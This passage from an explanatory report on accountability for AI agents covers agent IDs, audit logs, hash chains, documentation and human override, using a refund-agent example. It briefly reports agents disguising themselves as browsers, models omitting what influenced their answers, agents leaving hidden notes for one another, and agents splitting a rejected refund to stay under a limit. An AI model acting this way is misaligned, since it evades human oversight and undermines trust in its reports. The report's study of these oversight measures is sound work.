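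*IDs for AI Systems* warns that even if an agent's ID doesn't name its user, timestamps and activity records could reveal who the user is. It also warns that companies could track an ID across sites, as they do with cookies, and that some might use it to rank or exclude people. In South and colleagues' design, the identity provider can see which services each agent visits. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that less anonymity could endanger people and deter whistleblowers.

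One remedy is for a trusted intermediary to hold the user's name and disclose it only for good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Another is a credential that reveals a single fact, such as that a real person is responsible for the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people, and would let agents without IDs keep using services. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents came up repeatedly at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, and asks why anyone wants to identify them.

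Few agents identify themselves reliably on the web. For seven of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), developers published a stable name and the internet addresses the agent uses, so that websites could check its identity. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

AI agents also have a reason not to identify themselves. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one site in five refuses visitors that declare themselves to be AI agents. Most of these refusals disappeared when the same agent claimed to be an ordinary browser. The measurement seems fairly dependable, since in a controlled test the method found 97% of the planted differences, with fewer than 1% false alarms. Because the sites rely on a name they cannot verify, they penalise agents that identify themselves and let disguised ones through. Signed requests would let sites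 verify agents, but this would fix the problem only if sites then admitted the agents they had verified.

### Measuring coverage and attribution

An inventory's coverage is the share of running agents that it lists. Nobody knows the true number of running agents, but an organization can estimate coverage by having someone secretly launch 20 harmless agents in the ways employees really do, including under personal logins. If the inventory lists 15 of them, its coverage of such agents is about 75%.

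The overlap between two searches gives another estimate of how many agents are running. Suppose a search of the code finds 30 running agents, a search of credentials finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. If the searches are independent, the total is about 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together the searches found 36 agents, or 90% of that total. The true share is probably lower, because an agent that one search misses is more likely to be missed by the other.

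To measure attribution, the shop could make 200 test refunds through known agents on behalf of known people, then give only the records to an investigator who did not see the test. If the investigator names the right agent for 180 refunds, and both the agent and the person correctly for 150, the shop can fully trace 75% of the refunds. It should count wrong answers separately from blanks, because a wrong answer may lead the shop to blame an innocent clerk. The test should also include shared keys and sub-agents. When three equally active agents share a key, an investigator who guesses will name the right one a third of the time.

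## Logs and audit trails

An investigator who knows which agent made a wrong payment still has to find out what information the agent had and how the agent used it. This requires a log, which is an automatic, time-stamped record of events in a system. The shop has to start keeping the log before anything goes wrong. AWS's *Incident response preparation AI systems* (2026), a slide deck from Amazon's cloud business, reports that customers often lack AI-specific evidence, such as prompts and outputs, model version histories, and traces of agents' decisions.

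### What to record about one refund

Engineers can often rerun ordinary software with the same input to see what it did. This works less well with a language model, which may answer differently the second time because most systems choose its words partly at random. The developer may also have replaced the model by then. The log therefore has to record what the model received and produced.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, includes prompts, outputs, tool calls and search queries in its minimum for logs. CISA's August 2026 guidance also covers the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), the agent's decisions and the model's lineage, according to Swish Data's *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*. To reconstruct a decision, an investigator also needs the settings in use at the time and any edits or approvals by staff.

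For the second refund on the $80 headphones, the log could look like this:

| No. | Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tue 14:04:51 | Request | Customer's message: headphones arrived broken; order number |
| 2 | Tue 14:04:51 | System in force | Agent's identifier; versions of the model, system prompt and tool descriptions; settings; $100 approval limit |
| 3 | Tue 14:04:53 | Tool call | Look up the order |
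| 4 | Tue 14:04:54 | Tool result | Headphones, $80, delivered; no earlier refund |
| 5 | Tue 14:04:58 | Model output | Proposal to refund $80; stated reason: item damaged |
| 6 | Tue 14:04:58 | Rule check | Refund rule, version 3: below $100, allowed without a clerk |
| 7 | Tue 14:05:00 | Tool call | Pay $80 to the customer's card |
| 8 | Tue 14:05:01 | Tool result | Payment accepted; processor's reference number |
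| 9 | Tue 14:05:03 | Model output | Confirmation sent to the customer |
| 10 | Thu 10:20:00 | Human correction | Clerk marks payment in entry 7 as a duplicate |

Entry 4 records that the look-up returned no earlier refund, so the database was at fault rather than the agent. If the log held only the query in entry 3, the investigator would have to run it again on Thursday. By then the database might include Tuesday's refund, in which case the agent would wrongly appear to have ignored it.

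Entry 2 can be short because the shop can store each prompt or rule once and refer to it by version number. Oswal and Cadeddu do this with action definitions. Their customers can redefine an action at any time, so each record points to the definition that applied when the agent acted. The model version is harder to establish if the shop rents the model from another company, because the shop can record only the version that company reports. If that company gives only a general product name, the shop can't tell from its log whether the model was updated.

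A refund above $100 would need another entry for the clerk's approval, recording the clerk's name, the information shown to the clerk on the screen, and both the proposed and approved amounts. If a clerk cut a $150 refund to $120 and the log held only the final amount, the agent would seem to have proposed $120.

### How an audit trail differs from a developer's log

Developers write logs mainly to find bugs. Each programmer decides what to record and in what format, and nobody guarantees that the logs are complete. An audit trail is a set of records complete and structured enough for someone else to reconstruct what happened and on whose authority. Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that most companies simply label part of their ordinary logs as compliance records.

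Tallam's design produces one record with fixed fields for each decision about an agent's action. The record lists the chain of delegation, starting with the person who first gave permission and ending with the agent that acted. It also holds the decision, the policy clauses behind it, reports from the systems that had to carry it out, links to related records, and a cryptographic seal. In the headphones example, the record would connect the payment to the employee who set up the agent and to the $100 rule that allowed the payment. Nobody edits a sealed record, so a correction is a new record that refers to the old one, as entry 10 does.

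Tallam's policy check contains no random step, so an auditor who runs the recorded inputs through the same policy again should get the same decision. This works for entry 6 but not for entry 5, where the model proposed a refund.

Auditors may get only some of the records, especially when several companies' agents worked on a task. Tallam therefore requires that even a partial set limit what could have happened. The auditor's reconstruction must include everything the agents did, and it may only get narrower as more records arrive. "The agents may have done anything" satisfies both conditions, so the auditor needs further facts to get a useful limit. For example, if three refund records are missing and the agent can pay at most $100 per refund, the missing refunds total at most $300. Tallam's test software met the requirement in every trial, but it implements only the core that makes policy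 decisions, and Tallam has not yet evaluated a full system with live agents.

### Legal duties and official guidance

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, to the developer's monitoring after sale, or to the operator's monitoring. The article specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces from a street camera against a database. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

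Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs, and Article 26 requires the same of operators. Both set a minimum of six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise, and both cover only logs under the company's control. An operator whose supplier holds the logs should therefore have a contract that guarantees access to them. None of the three articles mentions tamper evidence. Like the Act's other main duties for high-risk systems, they apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

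A six-month retention period for logs may be too short for some disputes. Article 18 requires developers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years. A job applicant who learns after eight months that software rejected the application may find that the developer can still explain how the system works in general, but that nobody still has the log of the decision.

ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging that became a draft international standard in 2025, could fill in some of the detail that Article 12 leaves open. The draft describes common logging capabilities and an information model for events. Under Article 40, the legal presumption that a system complies with the Act comes from following harmonised European standards that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. Following an ISO standard does not by itself create that presumption.

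The White House budget office (OMB) has set logging requirements for US federal agencies' computer systems in general. Its *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) requires agencies to store enough data to investigate attacks and to be able to retrieve and combine logs from several sources. CISA's August guidance, which helps agencies do this, sets a baseline of keeping logs searchable for six months and retrievable for one year. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA warns that a connected log source can still be useless if its data arrives late, lacks detail or has unreliable timestamps.

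A legal duty to keep logs doesn't ensure that they exist. Under an earlier federal mandate, 20 of 23 agencies missed the August 2023 deadline for the required level of logging, according to a government audit cited in Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). The agencies blamed staff shortages, technical difficulties and limited sharing of threat information.

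The fifth of the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA is to collect, retain and analyze evidence, and it comes just before the practice on shutting agents down. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, which means setting up a computing environment for one task and then discarding it. The order of the practices makes sense because a developer who discards the environment before copying the logs loses the evidence.

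The log may also be incomplete. Johnson reports that the agencies want testers to search their environments for hidden places where agents could leave notes for one another. Official guidance on evidence is still developing, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection among the agency's future activities.

### Detecting changes with a hash chain

Suppose an employee responsible for the order database edits entry 4 so that the look-up appears to have returned the earlier refund. The agent would then be blamed for the database's failure. An ordinary log might not reveal the edit, but a tamper-evident log would.

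Tamper evidence relies on a hash function, *H*, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Computing a hash is fast, but nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, the hash for each entry also depends on the hash before it:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), *e*(*i*))

Here *e*(*i*) is entry number *i*, and *h*(0) is a fixed starting value. Editing entry 4 changes *h*(4), which changes *h*(5), and so on up to *h*(10). Anyone who kept the original *h*(10) can recalculate the chain and see that the final value no longer matches.

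An employee who can also overwrite the stored hashes can defeat the chain by recalculating all seven, from *h*(4) to *h*(10), in a fraction of a second. The shop can prevent this by signing the latest hash with a secret key that the employee does not have. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to create one.

### Proving that one entry belongs to the log

Checking a single entry against a long chain is cumbersome. At ten entries per decision and 10,000 decisions a month, the shop's log reaches 1,048,576 entries after about ten and a half months. To prove to the customer's bank that entry 4 is in the log, the shop would then have to supply more than a million later entries, most of them about other customers.

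A Merkle tree needs far less. The shop first hashes every entry, so that *a*₁ = *H*(*e*(1)), and then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. With eight entries, the root is:

*H*(*H*(*H*(*a*₁, *a*₂), *H*(*a*₃, *a*₄)), *H*(*H*(*a*₅, *a*₆), *H*(*a*₇, *a*₈)))

If the bank already has the root, the shop can prove that entry 4 belongs to the log by sending the entry and three hashes:

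1. The bank hashes the entry to get *a*₄ and combines it with the first hash it received, *a*₃.
2. It combines the result with the second, *H*(*a*₁, *a*₂).
3. It combines that result with the third, which covers entries 5 to 8, and compares the outcome with the root.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The bank sees the full text of only one entry.

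A similarly short proof can show that today's log begins with exactly the entries in last month's log. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses both kinds of proof to help people find wrongly issued certificates.

### What the hashes do not prove

Neither structure proves that an entry was true when it was written. An agent that writes its own log can record a look-up it never made. The shop can reduce this risk by having the order and payment systems write the entries about their own actions, and by comparing the log with records that others keep.

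The hashes also don't prove that the log is complete. Numbering entries consecutively can reveal that someone has removed entry 7 from a batch, but a refund that was never logged leaves no gap. Detecting it requires comparing the log with an outside count. If the payment processor lists 6,204 refunds for the month and the log contains 6,200, at least four refunds are missing from the log.

Oswal and Cadeddu made a related mistake in an early version of their own system. When a customer exports records, the file must show which period it covers and whether anything from that period is missing. When the software could not determine whether anything was missing, it reported that nothing was, instead of marking the file as incomplete.

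Whoever controls both the database and the signing key can rewrite the whole log and sign it again. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that their design cannot prevent this. It only lets someone who holds an earlier export detect the change. The shop could therefore send its root to an outside auditor every evening. After that, it could no longer rewrite that day's entries unnoticed, though it could still change them before sending the root. If it also sends roots to the bank, the bank and the auditor need to compare them, since the shop could otherwise maintain two different logs, each of them consistent.

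Outsiders also need to be able to check the log without the operator's help, because the shop is a party to any dispute over a refund. For this they need the entry and its proof, a root from before the dispute, a public key they know to be the shop's, and software the shop doesn't control. Oswal and Cadeddu have published a verifier that customers can run without connecting to Aurite AI's systems. Few shoppers would use such a tool, but their banks or a consumer organisation could.

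### Delay and storage

Each link in a hash chain has to wait for the one before it, so if adding and signing a link takes 20 milliseconds, the system can handle at most 50 actions per second, and requests queue up at busy times. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a faster method in which the system saves the record, lets the agent continue, and signs shortly afterwards. They regard the choice as a security decision, because somebody could alter an unsigned record without leaving evidence. The shop hardly needs the faster method, since its agent makes one decision every four minutes on average.

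Storage also costs the shop little. At 5 kilobytes per entry, a month of refunds takes up about 500 megabytes. Large networks have to be more selective. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) reports that agencies had to keep copies of raw network traffic for only 72 hours, compared with at least 30 months for other logs. CISA chose 72 hours to balance the data's value to investigators against the expense of storing it. Its 2026 guidance recommends moving older logs to cheaper, slower storage if investigators may still need them.

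Reading the logs can be a bigger problem than storing them. Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organisation METR, told Congress in October 2026 that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in tests, as Johnson reports. Painter said this was because of the volume of data. Under CISA's guidance, an AI system's summary of a log is derived data, not the official record, and agencies should keep it linked to the original entries so that people can review and challenge the summary.

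### Privacy and trade secrets

A detailed log contains customers' names, messages and purchases, which makes it attractive to thieves. A customer may also have a legal right to have personal data erased, but deleting an entry would break the hash chain.

One solution is to store the customer's message, *m*, outside the chain together with a random number, *r*, and to put only *H*(*r*, *m*) in the chain. The shop can later delete *m* and *r* without breaking any link, but nobody can then use the message as evidence. Without the random number, someone could guess a short message, such as a phone number, hash the guess and compare the result with the hash in the chain.

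Developers may object that logs reveal trade secrets, such as a carefully written system prompt. A developer can instead publish a hash of the prompt and later show the text to an examiner, who can use the hash to confirm that it is the same text. The public would still be unable to judge whether the prompt was sensible. The AI Act similarly lets authorities demand logs from developers under Article 21, but Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets.

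### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

Entry 5 includes the agent's stated reason for the refund, which may not be the actual cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested how well models report what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked for cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may differ.

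The shop should still log the agent's reasoning, because it may contain clues, but should treat it as one more output. An experiment gives better evidence about causes. The shop could run the headphone request 20 times with the original look-up result and 20 times with a result that includes the phone refund. If the agent pays in nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second, the omission very probably caused the payment. The shop can run this experiment only if the log holds the full input and the same version of the model is still available.

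### The proof drill

A company can test whether its records are good enough by trying to use them. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas in The Regulatory Review, proposes a recurring exercise in which staff from several departments have a limited time to reconstruct one recent case that AI influenced. The time limit depends on the risk, and Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work.

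The team has to produce a short file that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end. The file has four parts:

- **Events:** the input, the output, the action and any human edits, all with times.
- **System in force:** the model or software version, instructions and important settings at the time, and approvals of any major changes to them.
- **Sources:** the information that shaped the outcome and where it came from.
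- **Responsibility and follow-up:** the person in charge of review, the checks that took place, monitoring data from the period, and the reasons for any later changes.

For the headphones, entries 1 to 10 cover the first two parts fairly well. The third part might cause trouble, because the team would have to find out which systems feed the order database. In doing so, they would probably notice that phone refunds never reach it, so the drill could expose the fault before anyone complained about a double refund.

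The team can redact or summarise sensitive details, or keep them behind access controls, provided that a reviewer can still trace the evidence. Bouzoukas limits the drill to cases in which a model's output changed a consequential step, so a company would not have to document every use of AI. If a drill fails, the company should fix the gap in its records and repeat the test, though the failure doesn't prove wrongdoing.

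The essay is a proposal and reports no trials, so it is uncertain how often companies would pass or whether drills would improve their records. The results would depend largely on who chooses the cases, since a team could pick easy ones for itself. It would be better for an examiner to draw them at random from the shop's bank statements.

If ten randomly chosen cases all pass, up to 26% of all cases could still fail, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 30 passes and no failures, that limit falls to about 10%.

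### Finding the cause of a failure in the log

Even a complete record may leave the cause of a failure unclear, particularly when several agents worked on the task. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models identify the cause. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

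A model searched the log for the error in one of three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly deciding which half contained the error. The best result was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent but only 14.2% for finding the exact step. Reading the whole log at once worked better for identifying the agent, and going step by step worked better for locating the error.

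Models scored similarly low on *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a set of 148 agent logs in which people had marked the errors. Models had to identify both the location and the type of each error, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

*AgenTracer* (2025) produced training examples by planting faults in successful runs and by replaying failed runs with individual steps corrected, so the cause of each failure was known. A small model trained on these examples to find the cause of a failure outperformed much larger general models by up to 18% on the logs from Zhang and colleagues. All of these results come from 2025, and today's stronger models would probably do better.

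Experts can agree well on what type of failure a log shows, which is easier than finding the step that caused it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, lists 14 types of failure. When experts sorted logs by these types for the paper, their agreement reached 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. High agreement doesn't guarantee that the experts classified the failures correctly.

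Until models are more accurate, an investigator should use an AI system's diagnosis as a suggestion about which entries to read first. The cause may also lie outside the log. A model asked to find the faulty step in the headphone refund would have to choose from ten entries, and it might well pick the look-up in entry 4, even though the look-up correctly reported what was in the database. The investigator would have to talk to a clerk to learn that clerks record phone refunds somewhere else.

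## Published documentation

A log helps the shop only after its agent has acted. When the shop chooses an agent, it relies largely on what the developer has published, because it can't see the training data and can't afford to repeat most of the developer's tests. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask who should read each publication and which decisions it might inform. The shop has to decide whether an agent can safely pay refunds below $100 without a clerk. Test results on similar payments would help it decide, but figures on the energy used in training would not.

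### From datasheets to system cards

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the ones supplied with electronic components. It would explain why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and what it is suitable for. A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document on a model's intended uses, data and test results. They wanted developers to report results separately for groups such as men and women, because a good average can hide poor performance for one group.

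An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, instructions and safeguards, which a card for the underlying model doesn't cover. Some developers therefore publish system cards for whole products. For example, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports that OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent covers tests for false statements, bias, resistance to misuse, and dangerous biological and hacking capabilities.

| Document | Main contents | Main readers | Decision it should inform |
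|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Origin, contents and gaps of a dataset | Developers | Whether to train a model on the data |
| Model card | Training data, test results, intended and prohibited uses | Developers who build on the model | Whether the model suits a task |
| System card | Tests of the whole product, safeguards, reasons for release | Operators, researchers, regulators | Whether to use the product, and with which extra controls |
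| Safety framework | Danger thresholds, tests, planned responses | Regulators, auditors, the developer's staff | Whether the developer should train or release a model |
| Algorithm register | Purpose, owner, data and risks of a public body's system | Residents, journalists, elected officials | Whether to question or challenge its use |
| Bill of materials | Components, suppliers, versions, dependencies | Buyers, security staff | Whether a fault or change affects the system |

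A safety framework contains promises about future models. It sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, commits the developer to testing whether a model has crossed one, and specifies what happens if it has (Zhu, 2026, *Silent Revision*).

Developers also use powerful models internally, where customers never see them. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers should disclose these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Some of this information could go into public system cards and some into private reports to regulators, since publishing it carries risks.

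Public bodies publish registers of the algorithms they use because people often can't choose whether to deal with a public body. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard combines a short public summary with a longer record of who owns a system, how staff use its output, and what could go wrong. Someone whose benefit claim failed could use an entry to find out whether software had ranked the claim and whom to ask about it. A register can also affect what public authorities buy, because Article 26 of the EU AI Act bars them from using a high-risk system that they find is missing from the EU's database.

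Public bodies read developers' documents too. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for choosing language models for the German public sector, scores documentation using criteria based on the code of practice for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. If a model's documentation is poor, the public body has to assess the risks itself.

### When a component changes

Suppose the refund agent has a tool that searches for earlier refunds. The model reads the tool's description when it chooses what to do, and the description includes an instruction to search before every payment. The supplier shortens the description and drops that instruction, so the agent starts skipping the search unless a customer mentions an earlier refund. The agent's credential is still valid, its payments are still below $100, and its log still shows permitted refunds. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that such an edit changes no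 code or package version, and that conventional tools for checking software components don't examine tool descriptions.

A bill of materials gives the shop a list to check the running agent against. In 2021, the US agency NTIA set minimum contents for ordinary software's bills of materials, including each component's supplier, name, version and dependencies. An agent's bill of materials also needs entries for its model, prompt template and tool descriptions. Oswal and Cadeddu cite *AgentRiskBOM*, a 2026 proposal for a bill of materials for agents.

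The bill should also include a hash of each approved component, much like the one Kaptein and colleagues propose for an agent's definition. Names and version labels are not enough, because a label such as "latest" can later refer to different software, and updating one library may also change the versions of others.

The shop can't hash a rented model because it never receives the weights, but it could run 30 different test refunds every night. If an update made the agent mishandle 10% of such cases, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one test failing would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. A failed test would show that the agent's behaviour had changed, but not why. To distinguish a bad choice by the model from an altered tool description or a compromised library, the investigator needs to know exactly which components were in use.

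Published documents go out of date for the same reason. In *LAAF*, a review of research on accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) warn that the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports that model cards on Hugging Face then had no category for versions. If a card doesn't give a version, readers can't tell whether it describes the current model.

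### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their sources of training data or publish a change log. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average of about 41 points, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell how much of a high test score comes from questions the model had already seen.

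The drop from 58 to 41 overstates the decline in disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators and states that it set a stricter standard for several of them. It also added four companies, including the two with the lowest scores. The researchers gathered the information on six companies themselves, whereas all 14 companies in the 2024 edition had submitted reports. Still, some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

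Developers publish less safety information about agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, with eight safety fields for each. Of these 240 fields, 135 had no public information. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and only four agents had their own system cards. Business platforms, the kind of product the shop would probably buy, lacked information in 66% of the safety fields, compared with 44% for chat products.

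The researchers relied on published information and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so a blank field doesn't mean that a developer did no testing. But a buyer can't use unpublished results. Tests of the underlying model can't replace tests of the agent, because many risks come from the agent's planning, tools and memory, which model tests may not cover.

Model cards also tend to be weakest on what can go wrong. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face from 2022. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of cards covered limitations. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that 12 of 18 popular cards had explicit sections on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse, but that sample is too small and selective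 to show that cards have improved across the platform.

### Whether documentation changes behaviour

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write. They then compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

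Weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%) for one batch of 16 models, with no significant change in the comparison group. They rose by 2.2% for the other batch of 26, against 2.4% in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This seems weak because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and would have affected the comparison models too. Even a reliable rise in downloads would not show that people chose more suitable models.

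*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) comes closer to measuring decisions. 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 other people used either a short card or a full report on an AI system to decide whether to recommend or reject the system. The choice of document made the largest difference to the quality of their work, and participants described the card as easier to digest. The study compared only these two formats, so it doesn't show how people would have done with no documentation.

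There is also some evidence that outside scoring affects developers. Every company that took part in the transparency index in both 2023 and 2024 published new information when asked for a report in 2024. On average, companies made information public for 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The index did not measure whether they also built or tested their models differently. Such evidence is scarce for accountability mechanisms in general. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies and found that researchers had argued for most mechanisms without measuring their effects.

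### Selective claims and unannounced changes

A developer chooses what to publish, and most readers can't check it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with few details of their methods. In its safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI promises to publish the scope and results of tests but allows itself to redact or summarise them. Published results may also be too favourable. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what independent users got.

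Even so, a selective document can be useful because others can hold the company to it. An auditor can compare a promise with what the company did, and an employee who learns that managers plan to skip a promised test can point to the text. A court can also use it. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. However, penalties also give developers a reason to write vaguer promises, because a promise to test "where appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to run a particular test before release.

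The promises can also change without readers noticing. Zhu collected the safety frameworks of twelve developers and compared successive versions, tracing 710 instances of commitments. Developers had published their own accounts of what changed in eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 30% of these changes and only partly indicated another 34%, for example by mentioning the general type of commitment affected.

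Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Counting new commitments as changes lowers that share to just under half. Developers were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one, clearly identifying 30% of weakenings and 48% of strengthenings in their accounts. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for faster AI research while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

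The exact percentages are uncertain because AI models did much of the coding and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The AI coders often disagreed about whether an account had announced a change fully or only partly, though the main pattern stayed the same when Zhu used different models.

An auditor who sees only the latest version of a developer's document may mistake a weakened promise for the original. Current rules don't solve this problem. California requires developers to justify a material change within 30 days, and the EU's code of practice requires a changelog, but a general description can satisfy both. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. They could also publish a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic did this for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

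### Measuring the quality of documentation

Completeness is the share of required items that a document covers. Documentation for the agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* covered 44% of the safety items. The list of required items should depend on what the reader has to decide. A developer could satisfy 90 of the transparency index's 100 indicators and still not publish the agent's error rate on refunds, which is what the shop needs most.

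To establish that documentation is accurate, someone, preferably outside the company, has to check its claims against evidence. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), jurors compared 48 machine-written model cards, section by section, with the files the cards cited. Only 26 cards had no incorrect sections. This method can miss errors in the files themselves, which is why *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for generating such cards, scores agreement with the sources separately from factual correctness. Reporting errors per claim is also better than reporting them per card, because a card with 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, has only a 36% chance of being entirely right.

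To measure whether the documents are updated on time, the shop can count the decisions its agent makes between a change and the matching update. If the supplier edits a tool description and corrects the bill of materials 14 days later, the agent will have made about 4,700 decisions with an undocumented component.

Page views and downloads are poor measures of use, because people may open a document without acting on it. An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could write two versions of the documentation for a fictional refund agent, identical except that one discloses that the agent can't see phone refunds, and randomly give 80 shop managers one or the other. If 30 of the 40 managers with the disclosure refuse to let the agent pay refunds without a clerk, compared with 10 of the other 40, the disclosure changed the decision for about half of its readers.

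## Human approval and override

If the shop decides to use the agent after reading the documentation, it still has to decide when a person can overrule the agent. An override is a person's power to reject, change or reverse what an AI system proposes or does. The shop's $100 rule gives a clerk this power over large refunds, but the $80 refund for the headphones went through without a clerk seeing it.

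### Five forms of human control

| Form | What the person sees | Time available | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The proposed action, ideally with the evidence for it | As long as the agent and the customer can wait | Approve, reject or edit the action |
| Approval on escalation | Only cases picked out by a rule or a low confidence score | The same, with fewer cases to share it | The same, but only for those cases |
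| Interruption | The agent's steps as they happen | Until the next step takes effect | Halt the remaining steps |
| Takeover | The agent's screen or half-finished work | As long as the person stays in control | Do the remaining steps by hand |
| Review afterwards | The result and the log | Hours to months | Reverse the action if possible, and change the rules for later cases |

People can interrupt an agent only if it works slowly enough. The refund agent paid for the headphones nine seconds after the customer's message arrived, so nobody could realistically have stepped in. Coding agents give people a little longer. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with such agents. The median turn by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 20 seconds, though one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

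Letting a person take over from an agent gives them more control but also more work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent whose users can take control of the browser. A user who takes over halfway through a task first has to work out what the agent has already done.

A rejection may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, points out that agents are designed to look for another way after a person refuses a request. If a clerk rejects a $150 refund, the agent might split it into refunds below the limit, so the rejection should also block further refunds on the same order.

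Organisations use most of these forms. *Documenting Deployment with Fabric* (Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues, 2025) describes 20 AI systems in use, based on interviews with practitioners. In seven, people used the AI's output as material for their own work, and in five they had to approve it. In four, a person decided only under certain conditions, and in the remaining four nobody could change the final output. One insurer's system denies simple claims by itself when its confidence is high and sends the rest to an analyst, so the analyst never sees the claims it wrongly denies with high confidence.

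Dhanorkar (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that developers exercise some control before an agent starts, by setting limits and planning tasks with it. They also watch it work and review the result.

### Article 14 and Singapore's advice

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures can vary, but they must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The developer builds them into the system or specifies what the operator has to do.

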